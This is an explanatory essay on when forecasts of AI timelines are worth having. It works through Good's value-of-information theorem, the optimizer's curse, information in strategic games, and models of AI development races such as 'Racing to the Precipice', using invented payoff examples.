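1. A project's expected value today is the average of its expected values after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. For the slow project, 0.38 × 3.68 + 0.62 × 9.03 = 7.
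2. After hearing the answer, the funder picks whichever project then has the higher expected value. She can still pick the slow one, so her choice is at least as good as the slow project after every answer.
3. If one row of numbers is at least as high as another in every column, its weighted average is at least as high too. So deciding after the advice has an expected value of at least 7.

The same steps work for any number of options and answers. If *P*(*e*) is the probability of answer *e*, and *EV*(*a* | *e*) is the expected value of option *a* after that answer, then

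Σ *P*(*e*) × max *EV*(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ *P*(*e*) × *EV*(*a* | *e*),

where the sums run over answers and each maximum is over options. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, puts this in words: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The left side is strictly greater if some answer with a positive probability would make her original choice no longer the best.

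This result is older than Good's proof. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, says later writers neglected her paper. The result also appears in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and Leonard Savage included a version in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to people who become more or less confident without learning anything for certain.

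The theorem guarantees only that, by the decision-maker's own credences, the cases where information hurts are outweighed on average. Information can still hurt on a particular occasion. There is a 14% chance that the adviser wrongly says "early" and leaves the funder 6 worse off, and a 24% chance that he rightly says it and leaves her 10 better off, so asking him doesn't dominate ignoring him. Even true information can mislead. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely and plans to stay indoors. She learns that it isn't raining and goes out, but it is windy, and she has a worse afternoon than she would have had at home.

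### Comparing advisers

A less accurate adviser may add little or nothing. If he is right 60% of the time, hearing "early" raises the funder's credence to 0.39, just enough to make her switch, and her expected value rises only from 7 to 7.12. If he is right 55% of the time, hearing "early" raises her credence only to 0.34, so she picks the slow project whatever he says. His advice is then worth nothing to her, although it makes her credence more accurate on average. His advice helps her only if he is right more than about 58% of the time.

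An adviser's usefulness also depends on the probability she starts with. The 80% adviser could change her choice if she starts between about 0.13 and 0.71. Outside that range, neither of his answers would move her probability across the 0.375 threshold, so his advice would not help her decide.

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. Suppose an assistant reverses one in three of the 80% adviser's answers at random. The altered answers are right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, which makes them exactly as good as the 60% adviser's. Anyone who can consult the 80% adviser could scramble his answers this way, so she can't be worse off than someone who has only the 60% adviser, whatever her payoffs or starting credence. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one source is at least as valuable as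 another to every decision-maker, someone could reproduce the second by scrambling the first.

Many pairs of sources can't be ranked like this. Suppose a second adviser warns in only half of the cases where AI is coming early, but never gives a false warning. Neither adviser's answers could be reproduced by scrambling the other's. The funder would do slightly better with the 80% adviser, by 8.56 to 8.5. But suppose a government that also starts at 0.3 is weighing an emergency measure that gains 1 if AI comes early and loses 10 if it comes late. It needs to be about 91% sure before it acts, and only the second adviser could make it that confident.

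Blackwell's result also gives forecasters a reason not to simplify their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster will settle on either 15% or 45% for early AI, each equally likely. If she tells the funder the number, the funder picks the slow project at 15% and the quick one at 45%, for an average payoff of 7.6. If she says "probably not early" in both cases, the funder always picks the slow project, and the average is 7.

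*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to forecasts for Indian farmers, who risk losing their crops if they plant before a false start to the rainy season. A 30% chance of a false start may be too high for a farmer whose livelihood depends on the harvest but acceptable to one with a secure income from elsewhere, so a message that the rains are "not expected" can't serve both. The argument assumes that people understand the numbers, and Aitken and colleagues recommend testing the wording with farmers first.

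### When information isn't free

The funder can subtract the cost of a forecast from the gain. The 80% adviser is worth hiring at a price of 1 unit of payoff, but not at a price of 2. Larger funders can justify spending more, because their payoffs grow with their budgets while the work of forecasting stays about the same. If each unit of payoff is worth $100,000, the adviser is worth $156,000, but he is worth only $1,560 to a funder whose grants are a hundredth of the size.

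Waiting for the advice also reduces its value. If she has to delay the grant until the adviser reports, and the delay cuts every payoff by a fifth, her expected value with his advice is 0.8 × 8.56, or about 6.85, so she would do better to fund the slow project now.

Pettigrew adds that people usually have to choose which evidence to pursue, so they should count what they give up by not pursuing the rest. Suppose the funder thinks the slow project is equally likely to pay 14 or 6 if AI comes late. Settling the question with a few phone calls would raise her expected value from 7 to 7.8. If the calls cost 0.1, the adviser charges 1.2, and she has time for only one or the other, she should make the calls.

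### Trusting a forecast too much

Good's proof assumes the funder gives her evidence the weight it deserves. Suppose the adviser is only tossing a coin, but she believes he is right 80% of the time. She picks the quick project whenever he says "early", and her expected value falls to 0.15 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 = 6.4. If she had known about the coin, she would have ignored him, and her expected value would have stayed at 7.

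| How often the adviser is right | Expected value if she knows this | Expected value if she assumes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 8.56 | 8.56 |
| 60% | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| 55% | 7 | 6.76 |
| 50% | 7 | 6.4 |

Overrating the 60% adviser does no harm here, because she should follow him anyway. If he were below about 58%, she would be better off ignoring him.

She loses 0.6 by following an adviser who is right half the time, and 1.56 by ignoring one who is right 80% of the time. If she is sure her adviser is one of these two, she should follow him as long as she thinks there is at least a 28% chance that he is the better one. That threshold is low, but it assumes the bad adviser is no worse than chance. Following a biased adviser who is right only 40% of the time would lower her expected payoff to 5.68.

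She may have no good way to find out which kind of adviser she has. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) explains that people generally can't tell whether an individual forecast is reliable, because checking it would take many identical cases. The paper proposes that forecasters insure their users by betting with them. Suppose a treatment is worth $10 to a patient if it works and costs her $2 if it doesn't, and the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working. She agrees to pay him $6 if it works and to receive $6 if it doesn't. She then gains $4 either way, which is her expected gain without the bet if his forecast is right. A forecaster can afford this if he makes many forecasts and adjusts them as he wins and loses bets, but someone who forecasts the arrival of transformative AI has only one such event to bet on.

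People can also trust a forecast too much by letting it replace what they already know. Aitken and colleagues describe a part of India where the rains have not begun by 26 June. The historical record of starting dates, taken at face value, gives a 9% chance that they will begin in the following week. Given that they haven't started yet, the chance is 42%. A farmer who knew the rains hadn't begun but adopted the 9% figure would be worse informed than before. Similarly, a funder who adopts an AI timeline from two years ago ignores what she has learned since.

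True reports can also mislead her if she forgets how they reached her. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. She is offered a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Before she hears anything, the bet has an expected value of −1/3, so she would turn it down. But if she uses the owner's answer only to rule out a colour, either answer raises the chance of teal to a half and makes the bet look worth taking, so she takes it every time and loses on average. She could avoid this by remembering that the owner says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre.

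A planner who follows AI companies' announcements faces a similar risk. A company that publicises only its successes can raise her credence in early AI month after month without announcing anything false. She can check for this, because the credences she might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, should average to the one she has now. With the 80% adviser they do, since 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 is about 0.3. If she expects to become more confident whatever she reads, she should either raise her credence today or discount what she reads.

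### The optimizer's curse

Planners often use forecasts to estimate each option's value, then pick the option with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the one for the chosen option will tend to be too high. Suppose the funder compares two projects that are each worth 7, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. Three times in four, at least one estimate is 9, and otherwise both are 5. The highest estimate therefore averages 8, so the project she picks is worth 1 less than its estimate, on average. With ten such projects, the highest estimate averages almost 9.

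Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average, which is also the average disappointment. Disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than they first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average from 0.22 to 0.54 for the case where neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart. In that case, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates what she will get.

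Even if the funder can expect to be disappointed, the project with the highest estimate is still her best bet when all the estimates are equally rough and she knows nothing else about the projects. When some estimates are rougher than others, the curse can also lead her to choose the wrong project. Suppose the true values of projects like these are spread around 7 with a standard deviation of 1. A speculative project has an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 2, and a familiar one has an estimate of 9 with a standard error of 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, she should move each estimate towards 7, keeping a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + standard error²) of its distance from 7. The speculative project's estimate keeps a fifth of its distance and falls to 8. The familiar project's estimate keeps four fifths and falls to 8.6, so the familiar project is the better choice.

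Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a view of how good such options usually are and treat each estimate as evidence. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a paper its author published a year after theirs that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates the typical value and spread from the options themselves. Good's theorem applies again to a funder who makes the correction. A funder who doesn't will tend to favour the projects whose benefits depend on the most speculative forecasts about AI, because those estimates have the most room for error.

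### People who would refuse free information

Good also assumed that people maximise expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that lets them give more weight to bad outcomes. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) shows that people who do so are sometimes right not to look for more evidence, because the chance of being misled outweighs the possible gain.

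For example, suppose a cautious funder values a project by starting with its worst payoff and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability that she gets at least that much. She is choosing between the slow project and a safe one that pays 6 regardless of when AI comes. If her credence in early AI is 0.3, she values the slow project at 10 × 0.7² = 4.9, so she prefers the safe one.

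Now suppose the 60% adviser offers to help for free. If he says "late", her credence in late AI will rise to about 0.778, the slow project will be worth 10 × 0.778², or about 6.05, and she will switch to it. Asking him would therefore give her a 12% chance of 0, a 46% chance of 6 and a 42% chance of 10. By her method, that is worth 6 × 0.88² + 4 × 0.42², or about 5.35, so she would rather take the sure 6 without asking. She would ask the 80% adviser, though, because by the same method asking him is worth about 6.56.

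Her refusal breaks Savage's sure-thing principle. If you would prefer one option to another whether you learned that some claim was true or that it was false, you should prefer it now. If the adviser says "early", the cautious funder keeps the safe project and loses nothing by having asked. If he says "late", she is glad she asked, yet she still prefers not to ask. Supporters of expected value see this as a reason to reject Buchak's theory. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* concludes instead that if the funder's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about accurate beliefs.

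People whose credences are ranges can also have reason to refuse information, as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discussed in 2008. Elga's coin example was one case. Pettigrew gives another, in which people betting on a marble from Ellsberg's urn prefer red to blue and also prefer "not red" to "not blue". Suppose someone offers to tell them whether the marble is yellow. If it is, the news makes no difference to either choice. If it isn't, "not red" becomes a bet on blue and "not blue" becomes a bet on red, so unless they are then indifferent between the two colours, they will switch bets in one of the two choices. They would pay not to be told before making that choice.

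Most evidence about AI probably doesn't work like this. A funder whose credence runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and who judges each option by its lowest expected value, would gain a lot from the 80% adviser, who raises her lowest expected value from 5.2 to 8.32. The trouble comes from evidence that could point either way. A hiring freeze at an AI company might mean that AI is replacing its staff or that progress has stalled, and hearing about it could widen her range of credences.

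The same reply applies to both the cautious and the imprecise case. These people avoid information because they expect to respond to it in a way they now disapprove of. If they decided beforehand what to do after each answer, and kept to that plan, free information couldn't hurt them, because they could always plan to ignore it. Elga would ask why they should keep to the plan when the time comes. An individual may not have a good answer, but a foundation can write the plan into its grant-making policy.

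The theorem can also fail when looking affects the payoffs or is evidence about them. Schwarz illustrates the first case with a reader who learns the ending of a crime novel and can no longer enjoy it. In an example of the second, you must choose between a black box and a white one, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she foresaw that you would look, and $2 in the white box if she foresaw that you wouldn't. You think the two equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do, you will conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by your present credences. Since looking can't change what is in the boxes, a causal decision theorist should not look.

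Evidential decision theorists have another reason to refuse free information. If you could see inside the closed box in Newcomb's problem, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and the predictor would have foreseen that. An evidential decision theorist would therefore treat deciding to look as strong evidence that the box is empty. Pettigrew describes a proof by Michael Nielsen that, within a broad class of decision theories, Good's theorem holds only for certain causal ones.

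One can reply that information about the novel's ending was never free, because learning it spoils the book. The same reply applies to a funder who would find an alarming forecast demoralising. The cases with boxes depend on a predictor who has arranged the payoffs according to whether you look. Nobody has set the arrival date of AI according to whether a funder consults an adviser in private, so she can ignore those cases. She could no longer safely do so if other people learned of the forecast and changed their plans.

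### Deciding whether a forecast is worth making

Before commissioning a forecast, a planner can ask which of her actions it might change, at what probability she would change them, and how much the forecast would cost. The funder would switch from the slow project to the quick one at a probability of 0.375, and should pay up to 1.56 for the 80% adviser. If her initial probability had been 0.05, even perfect information would be worth only 0.5 to her. The 80% adviser could raise that probability to at most 0.17, which is too low to make her switch, so she shouldn't pay him anything.

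Many forecasting questions about AI were not designed to inform a decision. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, a 2023 essay, cites a tournament question about how many papers on language processing researchers would post online by 2030. The essay suggests asking instead whether a particular AI safety research agenda will succeed, or whether funders will back the same organisations again, though it concedes that these may be worse as forecasting questions.

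The broader questions might help people prepare for decisions they can't yet foresee. Pettigrew shows that Good's theorem still holds when someone doesn't know which decision she will face, provided that she also learns from which decision has come up. But a forecast is worth less to her if the decision it would inform may never come up. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the funder will have to choose between these two projects, and she has no other use for the advice, the 80% adviser is worth about 0.16.

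Aitken and colleagues recommend judging a forecast for farmers by whether it changed their decisions, rather than by how well the season turned out. One season's harvest depends on much besides the forecast, and a farmer who sensibly buys drought-resistant seed may earn less in a wet year. Checking for changed decisions works only if people understand how reliable the forecast is. The funder who trusted the coin-tosser would change her decision half the time, but would have been better off not asking him.

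## When a forecast changes how rivals act

Good's theorem applies to someone deciding alone. When several people receive the same forecast and their choices affect one another, the forecast can leave them all worse off, even if it is free and accurate and they all respond sensibly.

### The farmers who could no longer insure each other

The economist Jack Hirshleifer demonstrated this in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) for people who trade to spread their risks. To illustrate with invented numbers, two farmers each have a crop worth 100, and a storm will destroy one of the crops, equally likely to be either. Each farmer values a harvest at the square root of its size. On her own, each has an even chance of √100 = 10 or √0 = 0, which averages 5. If the two agree in advance to share equally whatever survives, each is sure of 50, which she values at √50, or about 7.07.

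Suppose a forecaster publicly announces which crop will fail before the farmers have signed their agreement. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the announcement is 5 instead of 7.07. A guaranteed harvest of 25 would also have a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up as much as half of the 50 she would get by sharing to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded.

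Good's proof fails here at its second step, which assumes that the decision-maker still has every option she had before the news. Pooling requires the other farmer to agree, and the forecast removes his reason to do so. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* makes the general point that competitors, unlike nature, may change in response to someone's investigations. States and actions may then no longer be independent, and dominance arguments also require that independence.

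The harm depends on timing. If the farmers sign before they hear the forecast, each still gets 50. Hirshleifer thought this order more realistic for markets, where people trade continually and prices already reflect what everyone knows. This order is less realistic for AI. Two countries that don't know which of them will lead might agree to share the gains, but a credible forecast of the winner before they signed would end the talks.

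The harm also shrinks if people can do something useful with the warning. Suppose the unlucky farmer, once warned, can harvest part of her crop before the storm. If she can save more than about 17 of her 100, the forecast makes both farmers better off on average, even though it ends the pooling. Hirshleifer also noted that public information has social value when people can change what they produce in response.

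He also showed that people can gain a lot from private forecasts that are useless to the group. In his example, people trade claims to next year's corn, and each starts with an expected utility of 9.54. One person who secretly learns what the harvest will be can raise hers to 10.21 by changing what she buys, or to 10.88 by speculating first and then announcing what she knows. Her gain comes from the people she trades with, because knowing the harvest doesn't increase it. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust and they all stay at 9.54.

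People who disagree may even pay together for a forecast that costs more than it is worth to society. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces knowledge worth $5 to society. No owner would pay $100 alone to win $90 in bets, but several owners who each believe they have the fastest horse will share the cost. Investors with opposite views about AI timelines have a similar reason to pay for research that would settle the question.

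### Two laboratories in a race

Rivals can also lose from a forecast when they have no insurance to give up. Suppose two laboratories are competing to build some powerful AI system, which is equally likely to be near or far. Each can be careful or rush. These are the payoffs to one laboratory, again invented:

| | Near, rival careful | Near, rival rushes | Far, whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
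| Careful | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Rush | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Without a forecast, each laboratory should be careful whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, the laboratory gets 6 by being careful and an average of 5 by rushing. If the rival rushes, the laboratory gets 3 by being careful and 1.5 by rushing. Both are therefore careful, and each gets 6.

Now suppose both learn whether the system is near. If it is far, they stay careful and each get 6. If it is near, each does better by rushing, no matter what the other does, so both rush and each get 2. Before hearing the forecast, each expects 4, which is 2 less than if nobody had made one.

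If only one laboratory has the forecast, it rushes when the system is near and gets 9, and is careful when it is far and gets 6, for an average of 7.5. Its uninformed rival stays careful and averages 3. The table shows what each laboratory can expect, with the first laboratory's payoff first:

| | Second has no forecast | Second has the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First has no forecast | 6, 6 | 3, 7.5 |
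| First has the forecast | 7.5, 3 | 4, 4 |

Getting the forecast is strictly dominant for each laboratory, since it raises its payoff from 6 to 7.5 if its rival lacks the forecast and from 3 to 4 if its rival has it. But if both get it, each receives 4 instead of the 6 it would receive if neither did. Good's theorem correctly describes the gain of 1.5 or 1 that each makes if its rival's behaviour stays fixed. It doesn't cover the 3 or 3.5 that each loses when its rival becomes informed.

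A vague or weak forecast would do less damage. A laboratory that expects its rival to be careful will rush only if it thinks the system is more than 62.5% likely to be near. If a public forecast is right 60% of the time, both laboratories stay careful whatever it predicts. But if it is right 80% of the time, both rush whenever it predicts "near", and each expects a payoff of 3.9, slightly worse than with a perfect forecast because they sometimes rush when the system is far.

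An enforceable agreement to be careful would make the forecast harmless, because both laboratories would get 6 in either case. An agreement not to make forecasts would work too, but each laboratory would gain 1.5 by secretly breaking it. An outside forecaster may also find it hard to stay silent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which an informed AI adviser lowers the expected payoff of the side it is trying to help. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker will attack only if it thinks the chance of weakness is above 60%. With no adviser, the attacker does not attack. An adviser who can prove the defender's strength will do so whenever the defender is strong, so the attacker will treat silence as proof of weakness and attack. The adviser could avoid this only by committing beforehand to reveal nothing.

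A company that publishes its forecasts only when they are reassuring has the same problem, because its rivals and regulators can draw conclusions from the months when it publishes nothing.

### When a warning helps both

Some forecasts make the same laboratories better off. Suppose they know that the system is near, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous and either laboratory rushes, both get −20. Otherwise the "near" payoffs apply.

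Without a warning, each laboratory rushes regardless of what it expects the other to do. If its rival is careful, rushing has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6.1, slightly more than the 6 from being careful. If its rival rushes, rushing has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−20) = −0.2, compared with −2 for being careful. So both rush, and each has an expected payoff of −0.2.

Suppose a public forecast will reveal whether the danger is real. If there is no danger, both laboratories rush and get 2. If there is, a laboratory that rushes gets −20 whatever its rival does, while a careful one gets 6 if its rival is also careful and −20 if not. Rushing is then weakly dominated, so if neither laboratory plays a weakly dominated action, both are careful and get 6. Each laboratory's expected payoff is now 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, which is 2.6 more than without the forecast.

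The warning helps only if the rival knows about it. If one laboratory receives it in secret, the other keeps rushing and both still have an expected payoff of −0.2. If the other laboratory knows that the first will be warned, it does better to be careful, because its own rushing would now be the only cause of a disaster. Its expected payoff is then 0.6, and the warned laboratory's is 8.7.

Whether the forecast helps also depends on how likely the laboratories already thought danger was. If the chance is 15% instead of 10%, a laboratory that expects its rival to be careful no longer wants to rush, because rushing would give it 4.65 and being careful would give it 6. Both can then be careful without any forecast. An accurate forecast would reduce each laboratory's expected payoff to 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 6 = 2.6, because most of the time they would learn that rushing was safe, and both would rush.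 If they didn't trust each other and were both rushing already, each would expect −1.3, and the forecast would still help. Someone deciding whether to publish a forecast of AI risk therefore needs to consider what the rivals believe now, what they are doing about it, and how they would react to good news as well as bad.

### General results about information in games

Game theorists have looked for conditions under which more information must help. They predict behaviour using a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

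In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) disputed the common claim that a player can lose by becoming better informed while everyone else's information stays the same. Suppose only one of the farmers learns which crop will fail, and the other doesn't know she has. She refuses to pool when her own crop is safe and pools when it isn't, so she expects (10 + 7.07) ÷ 2, or about 8.54. But if he knows she has seen a forecast, he will realise that she would pool only if her own crop were going to fail, so he will refuse and she will expect 5.

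She loses in the second case because he knows about the forecast. Neyman argued that comparing two separate games hides the change in what he knows, and that both situations should instead be parts of one larger game in which players can be unsure what others know. He proved that if only one player's information improves within this larger game, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium. So a truly secret forecast can't leave the laboratory that holds it worse off in equilibrium, but the result doesn't rule out harm to its rival, or to either laboratory once both have the forecast.

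In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990), Kamien, Tauman and Zamir considered an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to a game but doesn't play it. They defined the set of outcomes she could make the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell each player, and used it to derive a formula for the value of her information. A maven who knows whether the AI system is near could give the two laboratories average payoffs of 6 each by saying nothing, 7.5 and 3 by telling one of them, or 4 each by telling both.

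The maven's power comes partly from threats. A laboratory would pay at most 1.5 for exclusive use of the forecast if the alternative were that nobody had it. If she can credibly threaten to sell to its rival instead, the laboratory would pay up to 4.5, the difference between its payoff with exclusive use (7.5) and its payoff if only the rival has the forecast (3). The price a forecaster can charge is therefore a poor guide to whether her forecasts do good overall.

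Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identified games in which everyone benefits from more information. In these games, one set of payoffs available with the information is the best for every player at once. They proved that those payoffs are then an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less information gives anyone more. The laboratories do not meet this condition when the system is near, because a laboratory gets its highest payoff, 9, by rushing alone, and that outcome is not the best for the other. If a lone rusher got only 5, the best outcome for both would be to be careful together, and they would meet the condition.

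Bassan and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any set of possible payoffs that has straight edges and in which the players' best outcomes conflict, there is a game with that set where one player prefers some equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. But information doesn't do harm in every game with a conflict of interest. The warning about danger helped both laboratories, even though each would still have liked to rush alone.

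In contests, whether a public forecast helps or hurts the rivals can depend on details that planners are unlikely to know. *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2015) analyzes competitors who each win a prize with a probability equal to their share of the total effort. Whether public information helps or hurts them depends on how the curvature of their effort costs changes as effort rises. If costs are proportional to effort, the information leaves their expected gains unchanged. For example, suppose two companies compete for a prize equally likely to be worth 40 or 80. If neither knows the value, each spends 15 and expects a net gain of 15. If both know it, each spends 10 and expects to gain 10 when the prize is 40, and spends 20 and expects to gain 20 when it is 80, so the average gain is still 15. *The value of public information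 in a Cournot duopoly* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2003) likewise finds separate conditions under which public information helps or hurts two firms choosing how much to produce.

### Public forecasts that people follow too closely

A public forecast can also do harm by drawing attention away from better private information. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want their actions to fit the facts but also to match what others do. It finds that a more accurate public signal always helps when people have no useful information of their own, but may help or hurt when they do.

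For example, suppose many organisations each choose a date by which to be ready for transformative AI. Each gives a weight of one quarter to getting the date right and three quarters to matching the others, perhaps because its board compares it with them. Their own estimates have independent errors, each with an average squared error of 1. Then someone publishes a much rougher forecast, with an average squared error of 8.

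If the organisations cared only about accuracy, each would give the public forecast a weight of one ninth, and their average squared error would fall to 0.89. But each knows that the others have seen the forecast too, so it is also a useful guide to what they will do. In equilibrium, each therefore gives it a weight of one third, and the average squared error rises to 1.33, which is higher than if nobody had published the forecast.

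Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that more public information is good except in very special circumstances, and that Morris and Shin's result favours transparency. In the example, the forecast does harm only if its squared error is more than twice that of an organisation's own estimate. If the two are equally accurate, publishing the forecast cuts the average squared error from 1 to 0.68. Svensson used equal accuracy as a conservative benchmark because he thought public information is usually at least as good as private information. In a reply with the same main title, Morris, Shin and Tong called his comment an important contribution and treated the size of the effect as the remaining question.

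Svensson's benchmark may not hold for AI timelines, because employees of AI companies can see unreleased systems and their private estimates could be much better than a published one. A widely read forecast by outsiders might then do harm by leading people with better information to plan around the outsiders' date. But most governments and charities know less than the best published forecasters, so the model gives little reason to worry about a forecast's effect on them.

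The result also depends on matching having no benefit for the group as a whole. If the organisations did work better by acting together, a common date could be worth some loss of accuracy. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) analysed a wider class of economies and found that a motive to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and total activity more volatile. *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information* (Angeletos, Iovino and La'O, 2011) found that Morris and Shin's lesson did not carry over to a standard model of the business cycle.

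### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report, contains the best-known model of an AI race. The report examines how the risk of disaster changes with what competing teams know about their capabilities. Each team has a capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

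Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team gets 1 − *e* if the winner succeeds, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

Two teams with enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2 each have a 50% chance of winning if neither knows even its own capability. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain is no larger than the loss, so both teams choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

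If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A weak team has little chance of winning unless it sacrifices safety, so it takes more risk. Averaged over the winner's possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is one third.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4. The trailing team drops its safety to zero to try to win, and the leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own to 0.1. With private information, the leader would have chosen 0.75. But if the capabilities are 1.9 and 0.5, the leader can stay ahead with full safety, compared with the 0.95 it would have chosen with private information. Overall, close races raise the risk by more than lopsided races lower it, and the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

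The same formulas give different rankings in other conditions:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always the safest condition, which they called "the curse of too much information". In the last row, though, public information is safer than private. With five teams, the number of teams affects safety more than what they know.

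A forecaster can't restore total ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues thought the situation in 2013 was close to it, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that have since built and sold capable systems know much more. Their realistic choice is between private and public information, and the model doesn't establish which is better in general. The model also deals with information about who is ahead, whereas an AI timeline forecasts how long the race will last.

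### When small leads matter less

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead gives each state a chance of winning that rises with its lead. How quickly it rises depends on the race's "decisiveness", *m*. If one state is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting its safety investment, its chance of winning is about 62% when *m* is 5 and 88% when *m* is 20.

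More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirmed that private information is never safer than no information, but found that public information was riskier than private only when decisiveness was high. In the case they plotted, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the ranking changed at a decisiveness (*m*) of 6. Below that, rivals who could see each other's capabilities took fewer risks than rivals who could not.

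This is because luck affects a race differently depending on whether rivals know each other's capabilities. When rivals know they are close, each takes large risks because a tiny advantage could decide the race. If luck plays a larger role, that advantage matters much less, so both quickly become more cautious. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that fear they are behind, and a small increase in the role of luck changes their decisions less.

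This model relates more directly to timelines. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress, or feel sure about how to achieve it, probably also think the race is decisive. If they are right, a convincing forecast that AI is close could make rivals take more risks even if it revealed nothing about who was ahead. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 required ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American scientists could forecast accurately how long the remaining work would take, and the government greatly increased its spending. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so better forecasts can't fully explain the increase.

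Emery-Xu and colleagues match other historical cases to their model's predictions:

| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South African nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had given low priority, and the first American satellite was launched four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and avoided setting off a race. These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it, since each has other possible explanations and they weren't chosen at random.

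The missile race may support the case for accurate forecasts more than the case against private information. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues also quote Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In both cases, a true and believable public estimate might have slowed the race.

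Knowing that a rival is far behind isn't always reassuring, however. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that trails in a technology race waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, provided it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

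### Newer models of AI races

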